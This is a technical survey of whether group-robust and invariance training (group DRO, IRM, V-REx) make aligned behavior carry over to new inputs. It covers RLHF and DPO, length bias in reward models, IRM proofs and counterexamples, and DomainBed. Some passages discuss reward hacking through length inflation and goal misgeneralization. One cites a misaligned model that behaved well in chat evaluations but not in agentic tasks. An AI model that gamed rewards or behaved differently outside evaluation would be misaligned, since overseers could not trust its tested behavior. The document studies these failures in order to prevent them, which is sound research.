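# Do group-robust and invariance methods improve the generalization of aligned behavior?

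## Why trained behavior can fail on new inputs, and what robust training changes

Group-robust training and invariance training aim to keep a model reliable when its inputs change. Group-robust methods train a model to improve on the group of examples where it performs worst. Invariance methods train it to rely only on patterns that hold in every source of training data. Researchers developed both mainly for image and text classifiers. Some now apply them to AI assistants, hoping that trained behavior, such as honesty or refusing dangerous requests, will carry over to situations that training did not include.

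Developers collect examples from a training distribution: the inputs and correct outputs that turn up in their data, with the frequencies at which they turn up. They then release the model into a deployment distribution, which depends on its users and their circumstances. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), looks only at the first. Given $n$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$ and a loss $\ell$ that measures how wrong a prediction is, ERM selects the predictor $f$ with the smallest average loss:

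$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Two predictors can both do well on this average and still give different outputs on new inputs. Which one training produces depends on the model's inductive biases (its built-in tendency toward some solutions over others) and on chance, such as the random starting values of its parameters (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022, *Goal Misgeneralization*).

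### A reward model that favors long answers

A reward model learns to score an AI assistant's answers from comparisons in which people chose the better of two answers. Suppose these people prefer complete answers. Complete answers tend to be longer, so a reward model can get most of the comparisons right by giving longer answers higher scores. A model that does this will score an answer too highly when someone has padded it without making it more complete.

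Length is the standard example of this problem in the literature. On a common test set, *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations between length and score of 0.37 and 0.27 for two reward models of about 8 billion parameters. These correlations alone do not establish a bias, because the longer answers may also have been better. The same ambiguity is present in the data used to train reward models.

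An *environment*, or domain, is a source of data with its own distribution, such as one website, one hospital or one type of prompt. A *group* is a subset of examples that share a property, often a combination of the right answer and some irrelevant attribute. For example, comparisons in which the better answer is longer form one group, and comparisons in which it is shorter form another. If the second group makes up a tenth of the data, a model that always prefers the longer answer is right 90% of the time overall but wrong on every example in the second group.

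A *spurious feature* predicts the right answer in training but may not do so elsewhere. An *invariant feature* has the same relation to the right answer in every environment under consideration. Invariance therefore depends on which environments are considered, and a feature that is invariant across all the training environments can still fail in a new one.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) use a more exact definition for reward models in *Reward Bias Substitution*. A feature is spurious if the expected true reward does not vary with it once the prompt and all the other listed features are fixed. They add that length is hard to classify because it carries some real information about quality, and that preference data alone cannot settle which features are spurious, no matter how many comparisons a developer collects. The missing information has to come from another source, which in group-robust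 and invariance methods is usually the way the data is divided into groups or environments.

### Old groups in new proportions, and environments never seen

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with realistic shifts, treat all data as a mixture of environments. If $P_d$ is the distribution of environment $d$ and $q_d$ is its share of the mixture, then

$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d, \qquad P^{\text{test}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{test}} P_d$$

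In *subpopulation shift*, every test environment also occurs in training and only their proportions change. One of the benchmark's models, which identifies land use from satellite images, was right 55.3% of the time in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa, so its overall accuracy depends heavily on where the images come from. Worst-case training is justified here because the error on any new mixture is a weighted average of the errors on the old groups, so it cannot exceed the worst group's error. Lowering that group's error therefore lowers the maximum possible error on any mixture. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimizes the worst-group loss directly.

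*Domain generalization* is the harder case, in which the test environments do not occur in training at all. For example, a tumor detector trained on slides from some hospitals must work on slides from another hospital. The average training error no longer limits the error in the new environment, because that environment was not included in the average. Some assumption has to replace that limit. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) observe in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* that every domain generalization method assumes something stays the same between training and test environments, and that the methods differ in what they assume it is. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), for instance, aims to learn a representation of the data on which the same predictor is optimal in every environment.

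An AI assistant can face both kinds of shift. Subpopulation shift occurs if coding questions grow from a tenth of its traffic to half. Training it on conversations and then letting it operate software over many steps is much closer to an unseen environment, though a few such tasks in the training data would make it a hybrid. The second kind looks like the more serious problem for alignment. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which standard preference training made a misaligned model behave well in chat evaluations but not in agentic tasks, where a model acts through tools. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) tested alignment training inserted between pretraining and the final training stages. This training helped under favorable conditions, but it carried over inconsistently to behaviors that the researchers could not demonstrate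 directly, and small amounts of conflicting later data could override it. The paper's results come mostly from one simple setting, and most conditions had only one training run.

### What a worst-case objective buys

A toy case in Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, shows how the two objectives come apart. A developer must choose between two predictors:

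| | Error on half the domains | Error on the other half | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor A | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Predictor B | 0% | 50% | 25% | 50% |

With equal amounts of data from each domain, ERM picks B because its average error is lower. A worst-case objective picks the predictor $h$ that minimizes $\max_D \text{err}_D(h)$, the largest error on any training domain $D$, and so picks A. On yes-or-no questions, B's 50% error rate on half the domains is no better than random guessing.

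Whether A is the better choice depends on the deployment inputs. If a fraction $p$ of them come from the domains where B fails, B's error is $0.5p$, and A has the lower error only when $p$ is above 60%. Worst-case training lowers average accuracy by five percentage points on the training mixture and raises it by twenty on the worst mixture.

Worst-case training also protects only against failures that appear in the domains the developer has sampled. Suppose the training data come from three domains picked at random from a large family. With probability one in eight, all three belong to the half where B is perfect, and the worst-case objective also picks B. More examples from the same three domains would not change that choice, but sampling more domains would make it less likely. Dwork and colleagues prove that with $n$ training domains, the fraction of new domains on which the worst-case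 predictor exceeds the tolerated error shrinks roughly as $d/n$, up to logarithmic factors, where $d$ measures how flexibly the available predictors can succeed on some domains while failing on others.

The theorem assumes that at least one predictor is acceptable on every domain, which is true of A if 30% is acceptable. It also assumes that new domains come from the same source as the training domains, which is hard to defend for an assistant that moves from chat to agentic work.

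### Preference training, step by step

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF in three steps. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, collect human comparisons and fit a reward model to them, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. RLHF is now only one part of post-training, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and leading models go through many rounds of post-training. The formulas for RLHF still show where a spurious feature can enter training.

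The usual starting point is the Bradley–Terry model of choice. Write $r(x,y)$ for the reward of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$. Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. In the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, with $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the reward model $r_\phi$ minimizes

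$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

This is ERM over comparisons. If length helps on most of them, length lowers the loss.

The language model, or policy, $\pi_\theta$ then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The second term is the KL penalty. It measures how far the policy has moved from its starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Part of its purpose is to keep the policy close to the kind of answers that the reward model scores accurately, which guards against distribution shift caused by RLHF itself. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm in early RLHF, samples answers, scores them with the penalty included, and makes the better-scoring ones more likely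 while limiting the size of each update.

The best possible policy under this objective has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, \exp\big(r_\phi(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

So a small error in the reward can cause a large change in behavior. If two answers are equally good but one earns a bonus $b$ for being longer, full optimization multiplies the odds of the longer answer by $e^{b/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.02$, the value in one of Lamparth and colleagues' experiments, a bonus of 0.04 multiplies the odds by more than seven.

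Real training runs show the same tendency. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), reinforcement learning doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A version with rescaled rewards made comparable or larger gains in quality at 1,178 tokens, so the extra length was mostly padding. The first run used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a successor to PPO that compares several answers to the same prompt. GRPO's "groups" are these sets of answers and are unrelated to the groups in robust training.

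Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solve the formula for the best policy for the reward, which gives $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. What remains is a loss on the policy itself. Write $s_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ for the reward that the policy implies. The loss then has the same shape as the reward model's:

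$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

It is again an average over a fixed set of comparisons, and a preference for length can enter through it just as easily.

### Where a robust objective can enter

Robust training can first be applied to the reward model. A developer can replace the average loss with the loss on the worst group of comparisons, minimizing $\max_g \mathcal{L}_R^{(g)}(\phi)$, so that cases where the shorter answer was better get more weight when the reward model does poorly on them. A developer can also change what the reward model represents. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) does this to make scores less sensitive to length and to sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user.

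Robust training can also change the policy update. *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning* (Zheng, Shen and colleagues, 2023) uses an algorithm to sort the training data into groups, then trains the policy to maximize expected return minus a penalty on the variance of returns between groups. The returns still come from the reward model. If that model overrates long responses by the same amount in every group, the error adds no variance between groups, so the penalty doesn't correct it.

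A developer can also change which tasks the model trains on. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proposes selecting tasks by regret, the gap between the return a policy earns on a task and the best return possible there. An adversary repeatedly chooses the tasks with the highest regret, and the policy trains on them. For an assistant, that could mean training on many questions whose best answer is one line. The method requires that developers can generate such tasks and that the reward is correct on them. A length-biased reward model fails the second requirement, so changing the training tasks or the policy update depends on having a sound reward. DPO has no separate reward model, so a robust objective applies directly to the preference loss.

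### Capability can carry over when the intended behavior does not

A model can fail on new inputs because its skills no longer work there, or it can fail while still acting competently. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a game-playing agent on levels where a coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged every obstacle and ran to the far right, generally ignoring the coin.

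In this second failure, called *goal misgeneralization*, a model in a new situation competently pursues a goal that merely coincided with the intended one in training. Shah and colleagues apply the term only when the model could do the intended task in the new setting with a little tuning and its actual behavior fits some other goal. Their definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally or to want anything.

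The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) separates this from goal misspecification, in which the goal that developers supply is a poor proxy for what they intend. The long-answer example can be either one. If the labelers liked long answers for their length, the feedback was wrong, and regrouping the data won't help because the labels favor length in every group. If the labelers judged well but the reward model learned to reward length, the reward model misgeneralized, and robust training may help. In that case, the policy trained against the reward model is still pursuing the goal it was given.

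Most robustness benchmarks count errors without distinguishing the kinds of failure that caused them, so their results are an uncertain guide to alignment. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that plans with a world model and a biased reward model. Improving the world model makes the agent more competent in new environments, and therefore better at pursuing the wrong goal.

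Direct evidence also shows that safe behavior can generalize worse than competence. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026), models learned to imitate either a safe or an unsafe teacher. On the training tasks, they copied both about equally well. With language-model agents, the errors were 1.38 for the safe teacher and 1.00 for the unsafe one, a gap within the spread between runs. On new tasks, models trained to imitate the safe teacher matched it considerably less well than the other models matched the unsafe teacher.

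### What would count as a real improvement

A robust method improves generalization if it beats an ordinary baseline, trained on the same data with equal tuning, under a shift that nobody used for tuning. Published comparisons often fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

The oldest problem is that specialized methods were compared with weak baselines. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz implemented empirical risk minimization (ERM) carefully, with a modern network and standard image augmentation, it averaged 85.7% accuracy on PACS, a benchmark of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The best earlier result they found was 84.5%, from a specialized method.

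Methods should be compared on equal data because broader data can improve generalization without any special objective. When a method chooses its own training tasks, a fair comparison gives it and the baseline the same pool of tasks and the same training budget.

The condition on tuning is the easiest to break. Every robust method has settings to choose, and choosing them with data from the test distribution, known as oracle selection, uses information that a developer doesn't have when the deployment is unknown. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reject it as a valid way to benchmark, yet *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) still selects models this way and says so. A rule for choosing settings can also overfit the benchmarks used to design it. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, developed such a rule on two image benchmarks, then tested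 it unchanged on two others. The average gain over ordinary validation was 0.097 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.685 to +0.960, and the rule did worse than ordinary validation on nine of the fourteen test domains.

For an assistant, the test also has to include the answers that the finished policy writes, because a reward model can pass every check on stored comparisons and still produce a bad policy when used for training. When Lamparth and colleagues penalized length during training, the answers became shorter, as intended, but the model became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions.

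## What has been proved about invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues introduced IRM in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) with the example of a classifier that distinguishes cows from camels. If 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on grass, and 90% in another, the link between grass and the label "cow" differs between the countries, while the link between a cow's shape and the label stays the same. Ordinary training pools the photographs, which discards the information needed to tell the two links apart. IRM keeps each country's photographs separate so that it can use this information.

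### The objective and its practical versions

IRM divides the predictor into a representation $\Phi$, which extracts features from the input, and a classifier $w$, which turns those features into a prediction. Write $R_e$ for the average loss in environment $e$. The objective is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e} R_e(w\circ\Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi) \ \text{ for every training environment } e$$

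Invariant risk minimization is a two-level optimization problem because each constraint contains its own optimization problem. For squared error and cross-entropy, satisfying the constraints means that examples with the same feature values have the same average label in every environment where those values occur.

A regression example from the same paper shows what the constraint excludes. Let $X_1$ be a cause of $Y$ and $X_2$ an effect of it, with $Y = X_1 + \text{noise}$ of variance $\sigma^2$ and $X_2 = Y + \text{noise}$ of variance 1. The best prediction from both features is

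$$\hat Y = \frac{X_1 + \sigma^2 X_2}{\sigma^2 + 1}$$

If $\sigma^2$ is 10 in one environment and 20 in another, the best weight on $X_2$ is 10/11 in the first and 20/21 in the second, so no single classifier that uses both features is optimal in both environments. With $X_1$ alone, the best weight is 1 in both. IRM therefore drops $X_2$, even though using it would lower the training error. Worst-case training would keep it. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under standard regularity conditions, minimizing the worst environment's loss amounts to minimizing some weighted average of the environments' losses, and in this example minimizing any such average puts a large weight on $X_2$.

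Nested optimization problems are hard to solve with neural networks, so the paper also offers a practical version, IRMv1. It fixes the classifier at multiplication by 1 and adds a gradient penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \Big[ R_e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\|\nabla_{w\mid w=1.0}\, R_e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2 \Big]$$

The gradient is zero in an environment when scaling all the predictions slightly up or down would not reduce the loss there. This is a much weaker test than the original constraint, which requires that no change to the classifier would reduce the loss.

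Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, penalize differences between the losses themselves. Their variance version, V-REx, minimizes

$$\sum_{e} R_e(f) + \lambda\, \mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(f), \dots, R_m(f)\big)$$

for $m$ training environments. Group DRO guards against mixtures of the training environments, which have weights of zero or more. Risk extrapolation comes from allowing negative weights, which continue the trend between environments beyond the range of the data. If grass accompanies cows 90% of the time in one country and 80% in another, the same trend leads to 70% and eventually to 10%.

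Krueger and colleagues prove that a linear model must learn the true causes of the label if its losses are equal across environments. The proof requires three distinct interventions on every input variable, inputs that include all the causes, and a label that is equally predictable in every environment. The last condition is the easiest to violate. When one environment has noisier labels, equalizing the losses can make predictions worse in the cleaner ones, and V-REx did poorly in simulations of this kind where IRM succeeded. Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, argue that V-REx lacked a theoretical justification and propose a slight change to the penalty, replacing the variance with its square root.

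### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues made the case for IRM with an experiment on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They gave digits 0–4 one label and 5–9 the other, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random. They colored each digit red or green so that the color matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test environment. A model can reach 75% accuracy in every environment by using shape. Using color instead raises its accuracy in training but makes it fail at test.

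ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% at test, while IRM reached 70.8% and 66.9%. A model given only gray images, and so unable to use color, reached 73.0% at test. In Krueger and colleagues' runs, V-REx reached 68.7% at test and group DRO reached 22.3%. Color predicts the label better than shape does in both training environments, so relying on color improves training accuracy on any mixture of the two.

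The comparison is flawed because Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRM's settings partly by accuracy in the test environment, as Kamath, Tangella and colleagues point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021). On a benchmark version of the task, ERM, IRM and V-REx all scored about 52% when their settings were chosen using only the training environments.

### A two-bit problem where the practical version fails

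Kamath and colleagues reduce Colored MNIST to two bits. The label $Y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The digit bit $X_1$ is $Y$ flipped with probability $\alpha$, and the color bit $X_2$ is $Y$ flipped with probability $\beta$. Each environment is a pair $(\alpha, \beta)$, where $\alpha$ is the same in every environment and $\beta$ varies. The loss is $\frac{1}{2}(f(X)-Y)^2$, which equals 0.5 if $f$ always predicts 0.

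Take training environments (0.25, 0.1) and (0.25, 0.2), which match Colored MNIST. ERM predicts the average label for each combination of bits in the pooled data, where color is wrong 15% of the time. When both bits are +1, its prediction is

$$\frac{0.75\times0.85 - 0.25\times0.15}{0.75\times0.85 + 0.25\times0.15} \approx 0.889$$

When the digit bit is +1 and the color bit is −1, the same calculation gives −0.308, so ERM's prediction takes the sign of the color bit. IRM uses only the digit and predicts 0.5 or −0.5. In the test environment (0.25, 0.9), ERM gets the sign wrong 90% of the time, with a loss of 0.985. IRM's loss is 0.375, the same as in training. Linear IRM, which restricts $w$ to linear functions and which IRMv1 approximates, finds the same predictor as IRM here.

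Now make the digit more reliable, with training environments (0.1, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.25) and test environment (0.1, 0.9). All three methods now predict the same sign as the digit, but with different degrees of confidence:

| Method | Both bits +1 | Digit +1, color −1 | Loss at (0.1, 0.2) | Loss at (0.1, 0.25) | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.9375 | 0.4464 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
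| Linear IRM | 0.9557 | 0.2943 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The losses are the rounded values that Kamath and colleagues report. Recomputing ERM's test loss from its predictions gives 0.30 instead of 0.28, but the ranking stays the same. Linear IRM depends on color more than ERM does, although IRM is meant to remove that dependence.

The algebra shows why. Let $a$ be the prediction when both bits are +1 and $b$ the prediction when only the digit bit is, with opposite predictions for opposite inputs. In environment $(0.1, \beta)$, the IRMv1 gradient is zero when

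$$(0.9-0.8\beta)\,a^2 + (0.1+0.8\beta)\,b^2 = (0.9-\beta)\,a + (\beta-0.1)\,b$$

Both sides are linear in $\beta$, so an equation that holds for two values of $\beta$ holds for all of them. The solutions with $a=b$ are $a=b=0$ and the correct predictor, $a=b=0.8$. The other two solutions have $a+b=1.25$, with one of $a$ and $b$ equal to 0.9557 and the other equal to 0.2943. These two predictors use color and still pass the gradient test in every possible environment.

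Among the four solutions, the one with $a = 0.9557$ has the lowest loss while $\beta$ is small, so linear IRM selects it. Adding any number of environments with $\beta$ below 0.28 does not change this selection. Raising $\lambda$ does not help either, because it moves IRMv1 smoothly from the ERM solution to the linear IRM solution. Exact IRM excludes these color-dependent predictors because the average label for a given prediction changes with $\beta$.

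Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, attribute the failure to the form of the constraint. For squared error, IRMv1 makes the average of prediction times label equal the average squared prediction within each environment, but both averages can differ between environments. They propose requiring the average of prediction times label to be the same in all environments. In the two-bit problem, this condition forces $a=b$. Requiring equal losses, as V-REx does in the limit, also gives the correct predictor here because the digit is equally noisy in every environment.

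IRMv1 failed less severely in real networks. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on the corresponding version of Colored MNIST, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss, although IRMv1 was more clearly worse in a network that processed digit and color separately. Sampling error in small samples can also make linear IRM fail. With training environments (0.25, 0.1), (0.25, 0.2) and (0.25, 0.3), linear IRM finds the right predictor, but if sampling error shifts these numbers by a few thousandths, only the useless zero predictor satisfies the constraints.

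Even exact IRM can select a predictor that does worse in new environments when several features are invariant. Kamath and colleagues construct two such features. A predictor based on the first has a loss of 0.47 in every environment, and a predictor based on the second has a loss of $0.47 + 0.09\theta$, where $\theta$ varies by environment. If $\theta$ is negative in all the training environments, IRM selects the second predictor, which has the higher loss wherever $\theta$ is positive.

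### More environments than misleading features

Two bits leave open what happens when many features could mislead the model. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, study a Gaussian model with any number of them. A label $y$ is +1 or −1, and two sets of hidden features depend on it:

$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I)$$

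The invariant features $z_c$ have the same distribution in every environment, given the label. The $d_e$ environmental features $z_e$ have a mean and variance that depend on the environment. The model observes $x = f(z_c, z_e)$, where $f$ mixes the features without losing information. Rosenfeld and colleagues assume unlimited data and known environment labels, so any failure comes from the objective itself.

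When $f$ is linear, they prove that the best invariant predictor is the solution of the IRM objective if and only if the number of training environments exceeds $d_e$. With $d_e$ or fewer, some combination of environmental features looks invariant. Suppose two environmental features have variance 1 and means (3, 1) in one training environment and (1, 3) in the other. Their sum has mean 4 in both, so the same classifier on that sum is optimal in both. In a third environment with means (1, 1), the sum would have mean 2, and a different classifier would be optimal.

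Such a combination can also predict better than the invariant features. Scaled to variance 1, the sum in this example has a mean of about 2.83, which gives an accuracy of 99.8% when the labels are balanced. If the invariant features have a combined signal of one standard deviation, their accuracy is 84%. The sum then scores better on IRM's objective, but its accuracy falls to 0.2% in a new environment with mean (−3, −1). Rosenfeld and colleagues prove the general result that, with at most $d_e$ environments, a predictor that uses only environmental features can satisfy IRM's constraints and make fewer training errors than the best invariant predictor if the environmental signal is strong enough.

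Their nonlinear result is about the penalized objective. They draw a ball around the mean of each training environment, large enough to contain nearly all of its data. Inside the balls their predictor uses the invariant features only. Outside, it uses everything, just as ERM would. The fraction of training data outside the balls is at most

$$p_\epsilon = \exp\!\big(-d_e \min(\epsilon-1,\,(\epsilon-1)^2)/8\big)$$

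where $\epsilon > 1$ sets the size of the balls. With 1,000 environmental features and $\epsilon = 1.5$, that is about three examples in 100 trillion. The gradient penalty is smaller still, since it shrinks with the square of $p_\epsilon$. No realistic dataset could distinguish this predictor from the invariant one, yet in an environment far enough from the training environments it matches ERM on almost every input. If the environmental features also point strongly the wrong way there, its error rate can exceed 97%. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend all three results to V-REx and similar penalties.

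### Where IRM does have an advantage

Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, show that whether IRM improves on ERM depends on how the misleading correlation arises. Under covariate shift, the inputs change between environments but the relation between the full input and the label does not. In that case, both methods converge on the same solution and need similar amounts of data. But ERM stays biased even with unlimited data, while IRM can get close to the invariant predictor, when a hidden factor affects both the label and a misleading feature, or when the label causes that feature, as it does with color in Colored MNIST.

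Their guarantee allows the constraints to be violated by a small amount $\epsilon$. The solution is then within a distance of order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of the invariant predictor, and the number of samples needed grows as $1/\epsilon^2$, so halving the distance takes about sixteen times as much data. The proof covers linear and polynomial models and assumes on the order of $n^p$ environments, where $n$ is the number of input dimensions and $p$ is the degree of the polynomial. Experiments on versions of Colored MNIST agreed with the theory. IRM did much better than ERM when there were hidden factors or when the label caused the color, but neither had a clear lead when the researchers created the correlation between color and label by selecting examples.

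According to Kamath and colleagues' account of this work, IRM can beat ERM only when the environments' inputs overlap substantially. The constraint compares average labels only at feature values that occur in more than one environment. If each environment has its own kind of input, a flexible representation can give each one separate feature values and satisfy the constraint without learning any shared rule.

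Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove that linear classification needs much stronger limits on the distribution shift than linear regression does, and that out-of-distribution generalization is impossible without them. Even with those limits, invariance alone is insufficient when the invariant features contain all the available information about the label. Ahuja and colleagues add an information bottleneck, which favors representations that retain less information about the input, and prove that it fixes key failures in this case while preserving IRM's earlier successes.

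Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* that the remedy of compressing the representation as far as the training domains allow discards some invariant information unless the domains are diverse enough or another sufficient condition holds. In their experiments on PACS, raising the bottleneck's weight from 1 to 100 cut accuracy on sketches from 82.6% to 44.1% but hardly changed it on photographs.

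Vuong and colleagues organize the wider theory into necessary and sufficient conditions for a predictor to be optimal in every domain. Such a predictor must be optimal in each training domain, and its representation must retain all the invariant information. Optimality in each training domain is sufficient if, for example, those domains together cover every combination of causal and misleading features. They assume unlimited data in each domain, training domains that cover all values of the causal features, and inputs that determine the label's distribution.

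They also assume that the causal features contain all the information the input carries about the label. Colored MNIST violates this assumption because color adds information about the label that shape lacks, and the best predictor in each training environment uses color. The framework therefore does not cover the conflict between training accuracy and invariance that motivated IRM.

### How many environments, and how different

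The guarantees differ widely in how many environments they require:

| Result | Number of environments | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Arjovsky and colleagues | About $d - r + d/r$ | Linear model, $d$ input dimensions, representation of rank $r$ |
| Rosenfeld and colleagues | More than $d_e$ | Linear mixing of Gaussian features, unlimited data |
| Huh and Baidya | More than the number of spurious dimensions | Linear model, same label distribution everywhere, their own penalty |
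| Kamath and colleagues | Almost any two | Finite sets of inputs and labels, environments that vary smoothly with a parameter, exact IRM |

With 1,000 input dimensions and a representation of rank 10, the first formula gives 1,090 environments. Arjovsky and colleagues call their bound pessimistic and note that two environments were often enough in their experiments. Kamath and colleagues' result explains some of that success. When environments vary in only one quantity, as in Colored MNIST, two values of that quantity can be enough for exact IRM to identify the invariant predictors, but the result doesn't guarantee that IRM will choose the best of them.

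Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, replace the count with a measure of diversity. Their parameter $\gamma$ measures how far the average values of the misleading features differ between environments once the invariant features are fixed. In a linear Gaussian model where environments change only the link between the label and the misleading features, no amount of data can identify the invariant features if that link is the same everywhere. If the environments do vary, and vary in every misleading direction, the number of samples needed per environment scales as

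$$n^* \propto \frac{k(d-k)}{m\,\gamma^2}$$

for $k$ invariant dimensions out of $d$ and $m$ environments. Doubling the diversity therefore cuts the requirement to a quarter, whereas doubling the number of equally diverse environments only halves it. Their condition for exposing every misleading direction requires at least $d-k+1$ environments, although fewer can suffice if the misleading features have a simpler structure.

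In their synthetic tests, raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of invariant features correctly identified from 20% to 100%. On Colored MNIST, increasing diversity from zero raised worst-group accuracy from 61% to 84% for IRM and from 54% to 76% for ERM. The gain from more diverse data was about three times IRM's lead over ERM. IRM's penalty relies on differences between environments, but IRM led by seven points even at zero diversity, when there were no such differences, so some of its advantage must have another cause.

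Zhou and colleagues also prove that, under a hardness assumption, finding the invariant direction can be computationally infeasible even when the data are sufficient to identify it. They construct problems with as few as two environments in which an exhaustive search finds the direction from a moderate number of samples, but any efficient algorithm that found it would also solve a problem they assume to be hard. They do not derive this assumption from established hardness results, and their proof applies to worst cases. Efficient methods can still succeed when, for instance, simple correlations already show which features vary between environments.

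### What the proofs leave open for large pretrained models

To use these counts for a language model, a developer would need to know $d_e$, the number of misleading features the model can represent. If length were the only such feature in preference data, two websites whose users differ in how strongly they prefer long answers might be enough. But formatting, tone, vocabulary and agreement with the user can also vary, and combinations of them could remain stable across dozens of websites. Nobody can determine $d_e$ from a pretrained model, so the linear theorems cannot show whether a given set of environments is large enough.

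Rosenfeld and colleagues' nonlinear theorem resembles a familiar worry about alignment, that a model will behave as intended on inputs like its training data and differently elsewhere, and that neither the loss nor the penalty will reveal it. But the theorem shows only that such a solution exists and scores well, not that gradient descent would find it. A pretrained model starts with features learned from a vast amount of other text, and fine-tuning may change it only slightly. That could make such a solution less likely, but the pretrained features could also already contain the misleading correlation.

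A large model can fit every training example perfectly. Its loss is then zero in every environment, and so are the IRMv1 gradient and the V-REx variance. The penalties therefore cannot distinguish a model that learned the intended rule from one that memorized the data. They can affect training only while some training error remains, for example because annotators disagree or training stops early.

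Whether IRM can help also depends on how the labels were produced. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that when people label inputs by looking at them, the relation between input and label is often stable, which favors ERM. Preference comparisons are produced this way. If annotators apply the same standard on every website and the reward model receives all the information they had, IRM is unnecessary for a sufficiently flexible reward model with enough data. Real preference data may break either condition, since different groups of annotators can have different standards and may know things about the conversation that are not in the text.

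Finally, the theorems concern predictors that don't affect which inputs they receive. They don't cover distribution shifts caused by the predictor itself, such as the shift in RLHF when a policy is trained against a reward model.

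## Benchmarks on domains never seen in training

The theorems on invariance give conditions under which a method can succeed, but they don't show how often real data meet those conditions. Domain generalization benchmarks test more directly whether the methods work on real data. Experimenters hold out one domain, train on the others, and measure accuracy on the held-out one. Before 2020, papers that did this used different datasets, networks and ways of choosing hyperparameters, and some did not explain how the hyperparameters were chosen. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to compare the methods under equal conditions, and its results made ERM the baseline that later methods had to beat.

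### DomainBed

DomainBed contains seven image datasets. Two are versions of MNIST. In Colored MNIST, color is misleading in one domain, and in Rotated MNIST, each domain is an angle of rotation. PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet vary the image style, VLCS combines four older photo collections, and Terra Incognita has wildlife photographs from cameras in different places.

The first version compared ERM with eight alternatives, including IRM and group DRO. Several of the others try to make a network's internal features similar in every domain. CORAL, for example, penalizes differences in the mean and covariance of the features across domains.

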